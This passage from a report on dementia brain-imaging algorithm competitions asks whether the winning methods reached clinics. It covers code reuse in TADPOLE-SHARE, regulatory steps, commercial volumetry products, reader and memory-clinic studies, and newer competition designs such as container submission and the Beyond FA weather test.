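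Small test sets cause the opposite mistake, which is concluding that two programs are equally good because the difference between them isn't significant. Suppose that one program classifies six more people correctly than its rival out of 100, and the two disagree on 26 people. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 points worse to 16 points better. The difference isn't significant, but it could be large enough to matter, and only a larger test can settle it.

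Maier-Hein and colleagues note that the same difference in score may matter in one application and not in another. For a drug company measuring brain shrinkage in hundreds of people, a slightly more consistent program can make a smaller trial possible. In a memory clinic, three more correct answers a year help only if the doctor would have misdiagnosed those patients.

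## Has any winning method reached patients?

Clinical use would be the clearest sign that a winning program is useful, even if it won partly by luck. In 2021, Bron and colleagues concluded that most of the methods in the seven dementia competitions were not in clinical use, and that the field was "some way off" from clinical impact. They also found that outsiders could rarely get the entrants' code.

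The winning method most likely to have reached patients is the boundary shift integral, which won on whole-brain shrinkage in MIRIAD. It dates from the 1990s, and researchers had already used it to measure shrinkage in trials of Alzheimer's drugs before the competition began, so it reached patients in trials without the competition's help. MIRIAD's own contribution was a recommendation, cited by Bron and colleagues, that trials measure the change in ventricle volume directly.

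The winners in diagnosis and forecasting started from research programs that no clinic was using. CADDementia's winners are the easiest to follow.

### The CADDementia winners and their companies

The Copenhagen team that won first prize at CADDementia had a link to industry from the start. The companies Quantib and Biomediq sponsored the awards, according to the challenge's *Workshop* page. *Dementia Diagnosis using MRI Cortical Thickness, Shape, Texture, and Volumetry*, the paper by Sørensen, Pai and colleagues that accompanied the winning entry, lists Biomediq as the affiliation of one of its seven authors, Martin Lillholm. The organisers ranked entries by accuracy on patients whose diagnoses no team had, so it is hard to see how the sponsorship could have affected the result.

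The team's link to Biomediq grew closer afterwards. In a 2015 conference abstract, *Hippocampus MRI T1 Texture's Relation to Established Alzheimer's Disease Biomarkers*, Nielsen, Sorensen and colleagues disclosed that Mads Nielsen held Biomediq stock, that Lillholm was an employee and shareholder, and that the company funded research by two other members of the team. When the team described its method in a journal article, *Differential diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease* (Sørensen, Igel and colleagues, 2017), five of the seven authors gave Biomediq as an affiliation. The team therefore had ties to a company that could have sold the program if it had been ready.

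The team published more research. Sørensen, Lillholm and colleagues (2015) presented a poster applying the method to scans of 504 ADNI volunteers and to scans from AIBL, the Australian study. Biomediq also hosted an EU-funded training project, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. The project's PhD students were to enrol at University College London but spend most of their time at the company, developing measures of vascular and white-matter damage and a model of how dementia arises.

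In 2018, several of the winners helped to found another company, Cerebriu. *Cerebriu*, a profile on the start-up website The Hub, lists Nielsen, Lillholm and Akshay Pai among the founders, with Lillholm in charge of regulation and quality. Lauge Sørensen, the winning entry's first author, has worked for both companies since 2021, according to his website, *Lauge Sørensen*. In 2023, investors put more than 40 million Danish kroner into Cerebriu. Nearly 14 million came from Denmark's Export and Investment Fund (EIFO), which announced the deal in *Danish health tech business is going to change radiology* (2023).

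Unlike the 2014 program, Cerebriu's product, Apollo, analyses an MRI scan while the patient is still in the scanner, so that staff can decide at once which further images to take. In August 2025, the company announced a CE mark, which allows sale in Europe, for a version built into the consoles of Siemens Healthineers' MRI machines. It was still working towards clearance in the United States, according to Imaging Technology News' *Cerebriu Secures CE-Mark for First OEM-Embedded AI Product with Siemens Healthineers* (2025). The announcement gives no number of hospitals using the software.

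A company description on Brain Computer Interface Wiki's *Cerebriu* page lists stroke, bleeds and tumours as the first targets, with dementia to follow. The University of Copenhagen's *Research project will improve diagnostics and treatment of strokes with artificial intelligence* describes an acute stroke project with two Danish hospital partners, for which Cerebriu and the university received 13.4 million kroner. Apollo could still include some of the 2014 work, but the texture of the hippocampus and a method that took 19 hours per scan are of little use in software that has to find a stroke within minutes.

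The second and third prizes went to groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Imperial College London. The workshop programme lists only university departments for both groups, so neither included a company like Biomediq.

### Frog and the other forecasting programs

Frog's developers worked at Genentech, which could have used it to choose people for trials. The public record on Frog consists of research, but a company can use a program this way without selling or announcing it, so the lack of reports is poor evidence that Genentech never did.

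Zhang and colleagues ran the most thorough test since the competition, using three studies outside ADNI. They ranked five programs on each of three forecasts in each study and added up each program's nine ranks, so the best possible score was 9.

| Program | Sum of nine ranks |
|---|---|
| Frog's summaries with one neural network | 11 |
| Frog's summaries with one gradient-boosting model | 19 |
| AD Course Map | 20 |
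| MinimalRNN | 25 |
| Original Frog | 27 |

In a later comparison, the program that won TADPOLE came last, and the two programs that kept its way of summarising a patient's history came first and second. Someone building a product from TADPOLE would do better to use that way of summarising than the winning program itself.

Zhang and colleagues also put their trained models online, which few competition teams have done. The models use age, sex, education, marital status, a gene test, six brain volumes, two cognitive ratings and any earlier diagnosis, much of which memory clinics already collect. When tests were missing or only one earlier visit was available, the neural-network version performed about as well as competing models or better. But the researchers ran the models on records of past visits, and nobody received a forecast.

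A second TADPOLE prize-winner may suit a clinic better. No entry predicted ADAS-Cog13 scores better than chance, so Marinescu and colleagues split the money set aside for that prize between a Romanian school team and Steven Hill's group at the University of Cambridge. Hill's group had made the best overall forecasts among entrants who used only each person's latest visit. A doctor would need this kind of program for a new patient, who has no earlier visits.

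The University of Cambridge is now offering a working prototype that forecasts decline from patient information and MRI. Its developers built it to the ISO standards that device makers follow and tested it on past data from British memory clinics. The university does not describe it as based on a competition entry. Although still a prototype, it is probably closer to clinical use than Frog.

The winners of DREAM and MCI Neuroimaging published their methods in 2016 and 2018. Both methods were weak candidates for a product because DREAM's winning forecast hardly worked for people with MCI, and the MCI Neuroimaging method misclassified about four people in ten. These results suggest little clinical use, but they don't rule out attempts to bring the methods to patients.

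A winning method would also be hard to recognise if it had reached the clinic. Regulators list devices by maker and product name, and companies do not have to disclose that an algorithm began as a competition entry.

### What happened when researchers tried to reuse the code

It is easier to establish whether anyone could run a winning program than whether one reached patients. TADPOLE-SHARE, which began after the competition, asked teams to rewrite their programs in a common form so that other researchers could train and test them on new data. Each program needed one function for training, one for forecasting and one for scoring. The organisers held a two-day online event to help, and offered co-authorship of a paper as a reward.

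*An international study on the collection and combination of optimised algorithms*, a master's thesis by Mulder (2021), reports that the project counted eight programs. Three arrived by the deadline, four came a few months later, and one had not arrived when Mulder wrote, which explains why Bron and colleagues counted seven. The competition had 92 entries.

Mulder then tried to use the programs and ran into ordinary problems. One had no separate training and forecasting functions. Another split the data its own way instead of using the project's method. Two were written mainly in R, a different programming language from the rest. Some had bugs, and some ran only on the exact competition files. After what Mulder calls extensive effort, three programs could be retrained and tested on new data.

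Two of those three were the organisers' own baselines, and the third, EMCEB, came from the event's main organiser. So no outside team had supplied a program that Mulder could retrain.

EMCEB came third on diagnosis in TADPOLE, with an MAUC of 0.907 against Frog's 0.931. Bron and colleagues cite this gap as an example of a statistically significant difference that may not matter to a clinic, where ease of use could count for more. When Mulder ran EMCEB, its MAUC fell from 0.907 to 0.884 and its balanced accuracy from 0.805 to 0.773. Mulder attributes this to the rewriting of the code, though Mulder's thesis also used a smaller test set, with 197 people instead of the competition's 219.

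The aim was to combine strong programs, since averaging had worked so well in TADPOLE. Only three programs were available, and Mulder's best combination had an MAUC of 0.902, against 0.866 for EMCEB trained on the same data. The difference was not statistically significant.

The *tadpole-algorithms* code is still online, but nobody had changed it for more than three years when Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open software, last checked. The programs listed there include EMCEB and MinimalRNN but not Frog. The programs depend on particular versions of other software from around 2020, so a hospital's programmers would have to recreate an old set-up or update the code and test everything again.

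### From winning code to a medical device

Code that other researchers can run needs much more work before a doctor may use it on a patient. For a hospital to run the Copenhagen team's CADDementia program on the retired teacher's scan, the team or a company would have had to do the following.

1. State the intended use, which means naming the patients, the type of scan, the user and the decision. "Sort people into normal, MCI and AD" is a research task. A device needs something closer to "help a neurologist judge whether the shrinkage on the MRI of a person over 55 with memory complaints is typical of Alzheimer's disease". The later steps all test the program against this sentence.
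2. Make sure it may use the data. Reinke and colleagues found that licences barring commercial use made up 44% of those on competition data sets from 2018 to 2023, and that only 41% of tasks had an unambiguous licence. A company that trained on such data might have to start again with its own.
3. Freeze one version. The team had entered two. The manufacturer has to choose one and also fix the version of every component, because a new release of FreeSurfer could change the measurements.
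4. Set up quality management, which means written procedures, records of each design decision, and a list of what could go wrong and how the software guards against it. The program has to notice a scan it can't read. In the Finnish hospital archive, researchers had to discard about one scan in six, and a competition team rarely sees such scans.
5. Collect clinical evidence from patients who fit the intended use, preferably by comparing doctors who have the program with doctors who don't.
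6. Get regulatory clearance. In Europe this leads to a CE mark. In the United States, the maker of an imaging program can often get clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by showing that the program is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. That does not require proof that patients do better.
7. Connect the program to the hospital's systems, so that it receives scans automatically and the result appears where the radiologist writes the report. Nineteen hours of computing per scan might be acceptable for an appointment the following week, but someone has to deal with the scans that fail overnight.
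8. Find someone to pay. Medical Device Network reports that Brainreader, which sells software for measuring brain volumes, expects new American billing codes for such measurements to make payment easier. A program that offers a diagnosis could not count on the same codes.
9. Monitor the program after release, since a new scanner or a change in which patients doctors refer can lower its accuracy without anyone noticing.

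A competition supplies a small part of the fifth step. Prize money also covers little of the cost of bringing a method to patients. Among the competitions with cash awards that Reinke and colleagues examined, the typical prize was about €1,800. Cerebriu's investors put in roughly €5 million in one round, when the company already had a product.

### Competitions that led to software in use

Few algorithms from any field of medical imaging have reached clinical use, according to Reinke and colleagues, so dementia is not an exception. Their example of a product that did come out of a competition is MammoScreen, which helps radiologists find breast cancer on mammograms. It grew out of the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, part of the same series as the 2014 dementia contest. The French company Therapixel developed it further, and the FDA cleared it (K192854).

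The competition's organisers tested the best programs on mammograms from the United States and Sweden, and no program working alone matched the radiologists in either country. Combining the programs with an American radiologist's reading did better than the radiologist alone. A contest that ranked programs only against each other would not have shown either result. The second result also fits how hospitals use such software, alongside a radiologist.

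DeepISLES merges leading entries from ISLES 2022, a competition in which teams outlined strokes on MRI. TADPOLE-SHARE was meant to combine entries in the same way, but that requires programs that run. The DeepISLES developers compared their tool with human experts on scans from outside the competition. Agreement with experts on such scans is stronger evidence than a leaderboard ranking, though it covers only part of the fifth step.

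The third kind of success is a method that other researchers adopt. Reinke and colleagues name nnU-Net as a landmark that emerged from competitions. It outlines structures on scans and chooses the network's settings to suit each new set of training images, so researchers can use it for livers or brain lesions without designing a network themselves. VALDO's two best microbleed programs used it. A hospital may be using software built with nnU-Net, but that software would need its own clearance, and the patient's doctor would probably never see the name nnU-Net.

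Dementia's winners have had this sort of influence on a smaller scale, such as Frog's summaries and MIRIAD's advice on measuring ventricles.

### Why mammography and not dementia?

The table compares MammoScreen with three dementia winners on features that might explain the difference.

| | Can a doctor see the finding on the scan? | Company on the team or behind it | Next step after a positive result | Outcome |
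|---|---|---|---|---|
| MammoScreen | Yes, a local lesion | Therapixel | More images, then a biopsy | FDA clearance |
| CADDementia winner | Only as general shrinkage | Biomediq | None specific in 2014 | Research papers |
| Frog | No, it is a forecast | Genentech | Possibly a place in a drug trial | Research tests |
| VALDO microbleed winner | Yes, a local lesion | – | Caution with some treatments | Competition result |

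*Challenges of implementing computer-aided diagnostic models for neuroimages in a clinical setting* (2023) contrasts conditions that leave a local lesion with those, including Alzheimer's disease, that change the brain diffusely. When software points to a lesion, a radiologist can look at the spot and agree or disagree. Diffuse change is harder to judge unaided, so a computer can add more there, but the doctor is also less likely to catch its mistakes. Even for microbleeds, which are visible spots, VALDO's organisers judged the programs too inconsistent to use on individual patients.

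Mammography also had screening programmes. Many countries invite healthy women for regular mammograms, so there are millions of images, and a biopsy or a few years of follow-up shows who had cancer. A company whose software saves radiologists time on that many images can find buyers. Nobody screens the population for dementia with MRI, and a memory clinic sees far fewer patients, whose diagnoses often remain uncertain.

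Having a company behind the team explains less than one might expect, because both CADDementia's winner and Frog had one. Cerebriu is the most informative case. Many of the same people, with investors and a head of regulation, brought brain-scan software to market within seven years of founding the company, but they chose to target stroke, bleeding and tumours instead of the task they had won. This is only one company, and advances in neural networks after 2014 may have influenced its choice. Still, it suggests that a lack of ability or business connections was not the main obstacle to bringing the winning method to patients.

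The most convincing explanation is that the programs' results do not change what a doctor can do next. A suspicious mammogram leads to a biopsy, and a stroke on MRI can change treatment within the hour. In 2014, doctors had other ways of finding out whether someone had MCI or AD, and no drug depended on the answer. The drugs that clear amyloid do depend on a test result, but none of the winning programs replaces that test.

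The same drugs may have made a different competition, VALDO, more relevant. The drugs can cause bleeding in the brain, so doctors look for microbleeds before and during treatment. VALDO's organisers set the task of detecting microbleeds in 2021 with population research in mind, but a reliable program could now help doctors make treatment decisions that depend on the microbleed count. It could use scans that patients are already having, and radiologists could check the lesions it marks.

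## Which imaging software do memory clinics use, and how was it tested?

In most memory clinics, a radiologist reads the scan by eye. To assess the hippocampus, the radiologist looks at a front-view slice of the brain and grades each side from 0 (no shrinkage) to 4 (severe) on the medial temporal atrophy (MTA) scale. Similar scales cover shrinkage of the cortex and damage to the white matter. *Imaging biomarkers of dementia* recommends all three for routine use. They work on CT as well as MRI, so unlike software that needs a detailed MRI, they can be used for the many patients who have a CT first. *Real‐World Patient Eligibility for Alzheimer's Disease Anti‐Amyloid Therapy* describes starting with CT as common in Stockholm, where CT is easier to get.

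*MRI visual rating scales in the diagnosis of dementia* tested the scales on 184 people whose diagnosis an autopsy had confirmed, and found that a doctor can apply the whole set in under three minutes. When a program combined the ratings, it was as accurate as experts who looked at the scans without any scale. But the ratings are coarse and depend on the rater's experience. *Automatic MRI Volumetry Assisted Visual Assessment of the Medial Temporal Lobe* points out that they also need different cut-offs at different ages, since some shrinkage is normal at 80.

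### How many clinics use software?

The best figures come from *Dementia imaging in clinical practice* (Vernooij, Pizzini and colleagues, 2019), a 2017 survey of European radiologists with answers from 193 centres in 28 countries. About 75% of the centres used visual rating scales, although a third of these were not entirely confident in using them. Only 11 centres (5.7%) regularly measured brain volumes with software, while 35 did so in specific cases and 147 never did. Most of the 147 had no access to the software, and about half thought it would take too long.

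Of the 46 centres that used volume measurements, 20 ran FreeSurfer, a free research program that is not cleared for clinical use. FreeSurfer also supplied measurements for MCI Neuroimaging and the CADDementia winner. Eight centres used NeuroQuant, a commercial product, and two used software from the Belgian company icometrix.

Fewer than 5% of the people invited to the survey replied, and most respondents were specialists, many at university hospitals. Vernooij and colleagues think that enthusiasts were overrepresented, so the true share of centres using software in 2017 was probably even lower. The share has probably risen since, because most of the companies that now sell such software were new at the time or did not yet exist.

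### From a scan to a percentile

Volumetry software measures brain structures and compares them with those of healthy people. The products differ in detail, but they all go through roughly these steps:

1. The program checks the scan. Some products reject scans made with the wrong settings, and others flag movement for a person to look at.
2. It segments the scan, which means labelling each point as part of a structure such as the hippocampus. Some programs do this by matching the scan to a library of brains that people have already outlined, and others use neural networks.
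3. It corrects for head size, usually by dividing each volume by the volume inside the skull, because people with large heads have large brains.
4. It compares the result with a reference population, a group of healthy people whose scans the company has measured with the same program. The comparison allows for age and, in some products, sex.
5. It prints a percentile. If the teacher's hippocampus is at the 4th percentile, only 4 in 100 healthy people of her age have a smaller one.

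The last number depends on who is in the reference population. Suppose the teacher's hippocampus measures 6,100 cubic millimetres after correction for head size. The program subtracts the reference group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation to get a z-score, then looks up the share of a bell curve below that score. The reference figures here are invented.

| Reference group | Average (mm³) | Standard deviation | z-score | Percentile |
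|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers of about 71 who passed strict health checks | 7,500 | 800 | −1.75 | 4th |
| Everyone of about 71 in one town who does not have dementia | 7,200 | 900 | −1.22 | 11th |
| Strictly selected volunteers with an average age of 60 | 7,900 | 800 | −2.25 | 1st |

A radiologist who treats anything below the 5th percentile as abnormal would call the teacher's hippocampus abnormal compared with the strictly selected volunteers and normal compared with the town. Both answers are correct. The town includes people with other illnesses and some with undetected early Alzheimer's disease, which lowers the average and widens the spread. The third row is a mistake because it compares her with younger people.

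The size of the reference population also matters, and commercial ones range from about 100 people to about 8,000. If 100 people are spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 90, only about 14 are in the teacher's decade. Their average has a typical error of about 210 cubic millimetres, enough to move her from the 4th percentile to the 2nd or the 7th. Companies reduce this error by fitting a smooth curve to the data from all ages.

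### Two products, one patient

Zaki, Vernooij and colleagues (2022) ran the same scans through two commercial products in *Comparing two artificial intelligence software packages for normative brain volumetry*. The scans came from 20 people with AD, 20 with frontotemporal dementia (a disease that mainly affects the front and sides of the brain), 20 with MCI and 20 with no complaints. Quantib's product compares patients with a reference group of 4,915 people, all scanned on one machine, and allows for age and sex. Quibim's uses 620 people scanned on machines from three manufacturers, and allows for age but not sex.

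Two neuroradiologists independently decided from the printed reports alone whether each person's volumes were normal. They agreed well when both used the same product, with a kappa of 0.73 for Quantib and 0.82 for Quibim. Each neuroradiologist's own answers agreed only moderately between the two products (kappa 0.41 and 0.43). The first neuroradiologist reached the same specific diagnosis with both products for only eight of the 20 people with AD.

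The products also measured the whole brain differently. On average, it filled 77% of the skull by one product's measurements and 67% by the other's. The reference populations may explain some of the disagreement about patients, and the different ways of outlining the brain probably explain some of the rest. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, so the study gives no reason to prefer either product. In practice, a radiologist would also look at the scan, which might settle some disagreements.

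### What the companies had published

Pemberton, Zaki and colleagues (2021), in *Technical and clinical validation of commercial automated volumetric MRI tools for dementia*, searched the American regulator's database and the exhibitors at radiology conferences for volumetry products cleared for use in dementia. They found 17 products, each from a different company, and looked for published tests of them.

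| Type of evidence | Products with at least one publication |
|---|---|
| Technical: the volumes match hand-drawn outlines or established software, or stay the same on a repeat scan | 11 |
| Clinical: tests in people with dementia or at a memory clinic | 4 |
| Use in practice: effects on reporting time, costs or patients | 0 |

Six products had no qualifying publication. The definition of clinical evidence was generous enough to include drug trials that used a product's measurements as an outcome. Such trials show that researchers trusted the measurements, but not that the measurements improve doctors' diagnoses. All the products had regulatory clearance, but Pemberton and colleagues warn that clearance does not guarantee diagnostic value.

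Ten products could compare scans from two visits. Most did this by measuring each scan separately and subtracting, so the result includes the errors of both measurements. The boundary shift integral, which performed best on the whole brain in MIRIAD, avoids this by comparing the two scans directly.

The review's search ended in March 2021, and every company said it was planning more studies. Some have since appeared, but they are often small or involve the manufacturer. Wittens, Allemeersch and colleagues (2024), in *Towards validation in clinical routine*, compared MTA grades with an automatically calculated ratio of ventricle to hippocampus volume, and icometrix staff were among the authors. Bruno, Fagotti and colleagues (2025), in *Radiological Reporting of Brain Atrophy in MRI*, compared written reports, three rating scales and a commercial program in 43 patients. They still describe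 the use of these methods in clinical practice as limited.

### Do radiologists diagnose better with a report?

A reader study directly tests whether the software makes doctors' diagnoses more accurate. Doctors diagnose the same scans with and without the software, and the researchers compare both sets of answers with the diagnosis they count as correct.

Pemberton, Goodkin and colleagues (2021), in *Automated quantitative MRI volumetry reports support diagnostic interpretation in dementia*, tested a report their own group had developed. The report's reference population had 461 people, 382 of them from ADNI. Nine readers (three consultant neuroradiologists, three trainees and three image analysts without clinical training) each saw 45 scans twice, in random order. The scans came from 16 people with AD, 14 with frontotemporal dementia and 15 who had come to the clinic with memory concerns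 but turned out to be normal. The readers knew only each person's age and sex.

| All nine readers | Without report | With report |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (ill people rated abnormal) | 71.5% | 82.2% |
| Specificity (healthy people rated normal) | 78.5% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy | 73.8% | 79.0% |

Only the rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. The readers correctly flagged about 29 more scans of ill people and wrongly flagged about 8 more scans of healthy people. The gain outweighed the added errors in this test set, where two-thirds of the people were ill. If only 30% of patients were ill, the same changes in sensitivity and specificity would produce 32 more correct flags and 43 more false ones per 1,000 patients. The fall in specificity could be due to chance, so this harm is possible but not established.

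The consultants benefited most. Their accuracy rose significantly, from 71% to 80%, while the trainees' stayed at about 77%. The report did not help readers recognise frontotemporal dementia. Readers were more confident with the report, including in some of their false positives. With three readers in each group, the differences between consultants and trainees are uncertain, and the researchers calculate that a future study would need at least 30 readers.

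An earlier study, *Automatic normative quantification of brain tissue volume*, gave experienced radiologists the scans of 42 memory-clinic patients, along with percentiles from the 4,915-person reference population that Quantib also uses. Zaki and colleagues report that the percentiles improved the diagnosis of AD but not of frontotemporal dementia. Two studies therefore suggest a modest gain for AD in small groups of patients at specialist centres.

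### Patients as they come to the clinic

The software sometimes fails to produce usable measurements at all from scans taken at ordinary clinics. *Clinical applicability of quantitative atrophy measures on MRI* tested FreeSurfer and FSL, another free program, on the scans of 501 patients at a university memory clinic in Amsterdam and 231 at local Dutch clinics. The programs produced usable volumes for 94 to 98% of the university scans but only 68 to 85% of the local ones. Radiologists could grade more than 95% of the scans in both places, and their grades separated people with AD from normal people about as well as the volumes did.

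Morin, Samper-Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Accuracy of MRI Classification Algorithms in a Tertiary Memory Center*, studied 239 patients at a memory clinic in Paris. Classification by hippocampal volume, measured with the free program volBrain or the commercial program Neuroreader, had a balanced accuracy of 46 to 71%. A support vector machine that combined many of the volumes reached 52 to 85%, and one that used all the grey matter reached 52 to 90%. Two neuroradiologists had an accuracy between that of the two support vector machines.

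This supports the competitions' approach, since the same measurements were more useful when a learning method combined them than when a doctor had to rely on one percentile. An employee of Brainreader, which makes Neuroreader, co-authored the study, although the results did not favour the software.

In *Applying Automated MR-Based Diagnostic Methods to the Memory Clinic* (2015), Klöppel, Peter and colleagues ran a prospective study, meaning they planned the test before collecting the patients. Between 2011 and 2014 they screened 1,303 people referred to the dementia clinic in Freiburg, Germany. Doctors ordered an MRI for about a quarter of them. The researchers kept patients with strokes, depression or past alcohol abuse unless these fully explained the symptoms.

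Their program was a support vector machine trained on more than 1,600 scans from ADNI, the Australian AIBL study and four memory clinics. It classified scans as healthy ageing, AD, frontotemporal dementia or dementia with Lewy bodies. The table gives the AUC for telling each group from all the others.

| Group | AUC in the training data | AUC in Freiburg | People in Freiburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.97 | 0.97 | 18 |
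| AD | 0.96 | 0.76 | 122 |
| Frontotemporal dementia | 0.97 | 0.78 | 12 |

The program stayed accurate at telling patients from healthy people, but clinics seldom need to make that distinction. The 18 healthy people were volunteers who had answered an advertisement, and nobody had doubts about their memory. The program did much worse than in training at identifying which dementia a patient had. This may be partly because patients with a typical history often had a CT instead, so the MRI group contained the harder cases.

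Klöppel and colleagues had also decided in advance what would count as useful. The program had to give one diagnosis with at least 90% certainty in 15% of patients, or rule one out with at least 95% certainty in 25%. When predicting which people with MCI would develop dementia, it never reached either level of certainty. It identified 3 of the 12 people who developed dementia, and its AUC was 0.73, against 0.81 for the clinicians. When distinguishing AD from frontotemporal dementia, its certainty was always above 90%, but 91% of those patients had AD, so a program that gave everyone that label would have passed.

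The clinicians also rated their confidence, and were certain of the type of dementia in 42% of cases before the MRI and in 80% after seeing the scan and the radiologist's report. Ordinary reading of the scan had already removed much of the doubt that a program might have reduced.

### A tool in the doctor's hands

In the most realistic tests, the doctors treating the patients used the software themselves. The program PredictND combines cognitive tests, spinal fluid results, genes and MRI measurements into a score between 0 and 1, where a score near 1 means the patient resembles people with AD. In *Impact of a clinical decision support tool on prediction of progression*, Bruun, Frederiksen and colleagues (2019) followed 429 patients at four European memory clinics, 230 with subjective cognitive decline and 199 with MCI. A doctor predicted whether each patient would get worse, then predicted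 again using PredictND, typically about four weeks later.

With the program, the doctors changed 56 predictions, 29 for the better and 27 for the worse. They were right about 328 patients without it and 330 with it, which is practically no difference. Predicting that nobody would get worse would have been right for 345 patients, but it would have missed all 84 who did. The doctors' confidence rose by 4 points out of 100, which is not a benefit if their accuracy stays the same.

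The result was more hopeful for the 203 patients with a score near 0 or 1. For them, the program alone was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than the doctors had been without it, a statistically significant difference. Doctors who used the program improved by only 3 points, which could be chance. They may not have trusted it enough to follow its advice. Staff of Combinostics, the Finnish company that makes the tool, were among the authors.

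A companion study, *Impact of a Clinical Decision Support Tool on Dementia Diagnostics* (2019), recruited 779 patients to test whether PredictND improves diagnosis. According to *Potential New Approaches for Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias*, doctors changed the diagnosed cause in 13% of cases and became more confident, but their accuracy did not change significantly.

### Blood tests and new drugs

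Blood tests for p-tau217 have made it less useful to classify a single scan as normal, MCI or AD, because a clinic can get a more accurate answer by combining the blood test with cognitive tests and questions about daily life. Cost is not a great obstacle either. *Understanding machine learning applications in dementia research and clinical practice* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts blood testing at 200 to 500 US dollars and an MRI at about 427 Australian dollars.

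The scan may add little even without a blood test. In *Combining neuropsychological assessment and structural neuroimaging to identify early Alzheimer's disease*, Quek, Fung and colleagues concluded from a memory-clinic group that MRI measurements contribute little to detecting early AD beyond what good cognitive tests provide.

Telling dementias apart remains useful because a patient with a negative blood test still needs a diagnosis, and one with a positive test may have a second disease. *Challenges of implementing computer-aided diagnostic models for neuroimages in a clinical setting* notes that doctors seldom have to choose between Alzheimer's and normal, and more often need to know whether a patient has an early stage of Alzheimer's or another disease, such as vascular or frontotemporal dementia.

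*Data-Driven Differential Diagnosis of Dementia Using Multiclass Disease State Index Classifier* tested the PredictND method on that kind of question. The method reached a balanced accuracy of 82.3% over five groups at one specialist clinic, using cognitive tests and spinal fluid as well as scans. It did best on vascular dementia and worst on dementia with Lewy bodies. The result in Freiburg suggests such accuracy may not hold at other hospitals.

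MRI is now also used to check patients on lecanemab or donanemab for brain swelling and bleeding, which are called amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA). Wang and colleagues point out that this monitoring is expensive and that some patients live far from a scanner.

The T1-weighted scans that CADDementia's teams received are poorly suited to detecting swelling and small bleeds. Swelling shows up on FLAIR, a type of MRI that makes normal fluid dark, and small bleeds show up on T2*-weighted scans. More than 90% of the centres in the European survey already used both types of scan when they examined patients for dementia.

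A fair test of software for finding ARIA would compare radiologists with and without it on scans of treated patients, and count missed cases separately from false alarms. It should also cover several makes of scanner, given how much the performance of VALDO's microbleed programs varied between cities.

### Has any of this software helped patients?

Competitions test many programs on the same hidden cases, but no doctor uses the programs. In the reader and clinic studies, doctors do use the software, but these studies usually test only one product at a time, often one that the researchers or their co-authors developed. In dementia, neither competitions nor these studies have shown that patients do better. The closest results are the consultants' improvement in the reader study and PredictND's accuracy in patients with clear scores, but both concern the diagnosis or forecast, not what happened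 to the patient afterwards.

By April 2023 the FDA had cleared 82 artificial intelligence products for brain imaging, according to *Challenges of implementing computer-aided diagnostic models*. Of these, 58 process or manage images, 22 alert staff to urgent scans, and only two support a diagnosis.

One of the better exceptions is a program that researchers built at Geisinger, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, to look for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans that doctors had ordered as routine. It moves scans with a suspected bleed to the front of the radiologist's queue. The median time to diagnosis fell from 512 minutes to 19. The program did not have to be very accurate, because a radiologist still read every scan and a false alarm only changed the order.

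That helps the hospital's work, and faster treatment of a bleed plausibly helps the patient, although the figures measure only time. Most memory-clinic scans are not as urgent, since a dementia diagnosis rarely depends on whether a radiologist reads the scan today or next week. Scans for ARIA are more pressing because a radiologist has to read them before the next infusion.

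## Can a competition be designed to predict usefulness in a clinic?

The dementia competitions up to 2019 mostly tested programs on research volunteers, and no doctor took part. Organisers have since tried several changes to the format, each addressing a particular weakness. Some of the best examples come from competitions on stroke, brain tumours and prostate cancer, because dementia has had few imaging competitions in recent years.

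### Sending the program instead of the predictions

If teams download the test scans, they can study them, and the hospital loses control of its patients' data. Container submission avoids both problems because teams submit a packaged program, which the organisers run on their own computers. This became the usual format only recently. Reinke and colleagues found that until 2021, teams submitted predictions rather than programs for more than 70% of tasks each year.

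FOMO25, a 2025 brain MRI competition, tested teams' programs on scans from Danish hospital patients (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic*). The scans stayed on a secure computing cluster without general internet access at Denmark's National Genome Center. Teams first checked their containers with a free tool. They could then send any number to a practice queue, which scored them on 20% of the scans, but could submit only one per task for the final test on the other 80%. The organisers ran the containers by hand, usually within six hours, and processed 322 in the practice queue alone. A team could still tune its program to the practice scans, but that would not raise its final score unless the changes also helped on new patients.

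### Beyond FA and the weather

Running entries in containers keeps the test data private, but the people in that data may still differ from a clinic's patients. The 2026 diffusion MRI competition Beyond FA used containers and still tested entries on ADNI data.

Each team's program had to turn a scan into 128 numbers, and the organisers' standard classifier, a small neural network, then predicted age, sex and class from them. McMaster and colleagues compared 12 entries with two baselines, one that produced random numbers and one that averaged fractional anisotropy (FA) in each of 72 white-matter regions.

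The organisers also ran a test that the teams did not know about and so could not prepare for. A program can score well by picking up something unrelated to the disease, such as the make of scanner, and the score will not show this. McMaster and colleagues consider the conditions on the day of a scan a possible, rarely studied source of such errors. They looked up the weather in each scanner's city, averaged the temperature and humidity between 8 am and 6 pm, and tried to predict both from the teams' 128 numbers.

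For humidity, the random numbers came third, which suggests that the entries contained almost no information about it. For temperature, nine of the 12 entries had an average error below 10 degrees Celsius, and the organisers conclude that the scans and the temperature are "not entirely unrelated". That is weak evidence, because in a city with cold winters and hot summers, guessing a mild day every time might do about as well. Even if the link is real, it could arise because a program can recognise the scanner, which would indicate the city and therefore the climate. McMaster and colleagues say that researchers still need to separate the effect of the weather from that of the site.

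NODDI-SMT-UNet, the entry that best predicted temperature, also won on age. Its team had trained part of it on data from 30 people in ADNI. The organisers had not told teams where the test scans came from, hoping to encourage methods that work on any data. They acknowledge, however, that teams that had developed their methods on ADNI may have had an advantage, and they recommend that future competitions test on a group of people whose data no team can get.

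Using one classifier for every entry also caused problems. The organisers left two entries out of the comparisons for age and weather because their errors were extreme, exceeding 29,000 years for age. These entries probably produced numbers on a scale that the shared classifier could not handle. Yet one of them, TractoPCA, produced a number that correlated with amyloid in spinal fluid among the 46 people who had that measurement. An entry may therefore score poorly because it does not suit the test, even if it has picked up something about the disease.

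The leading entries had close scores, and McMaster and colleagues warn that the ranking may exaggerate the differences. They also write that the scores measure how much information the numbers contain and are "not … indicators of clinical utility". The competition was a careful comparison of ways to summarise a diffusion scan, but a memory clinic could not use it to choose software.

### Test data from many hospitals

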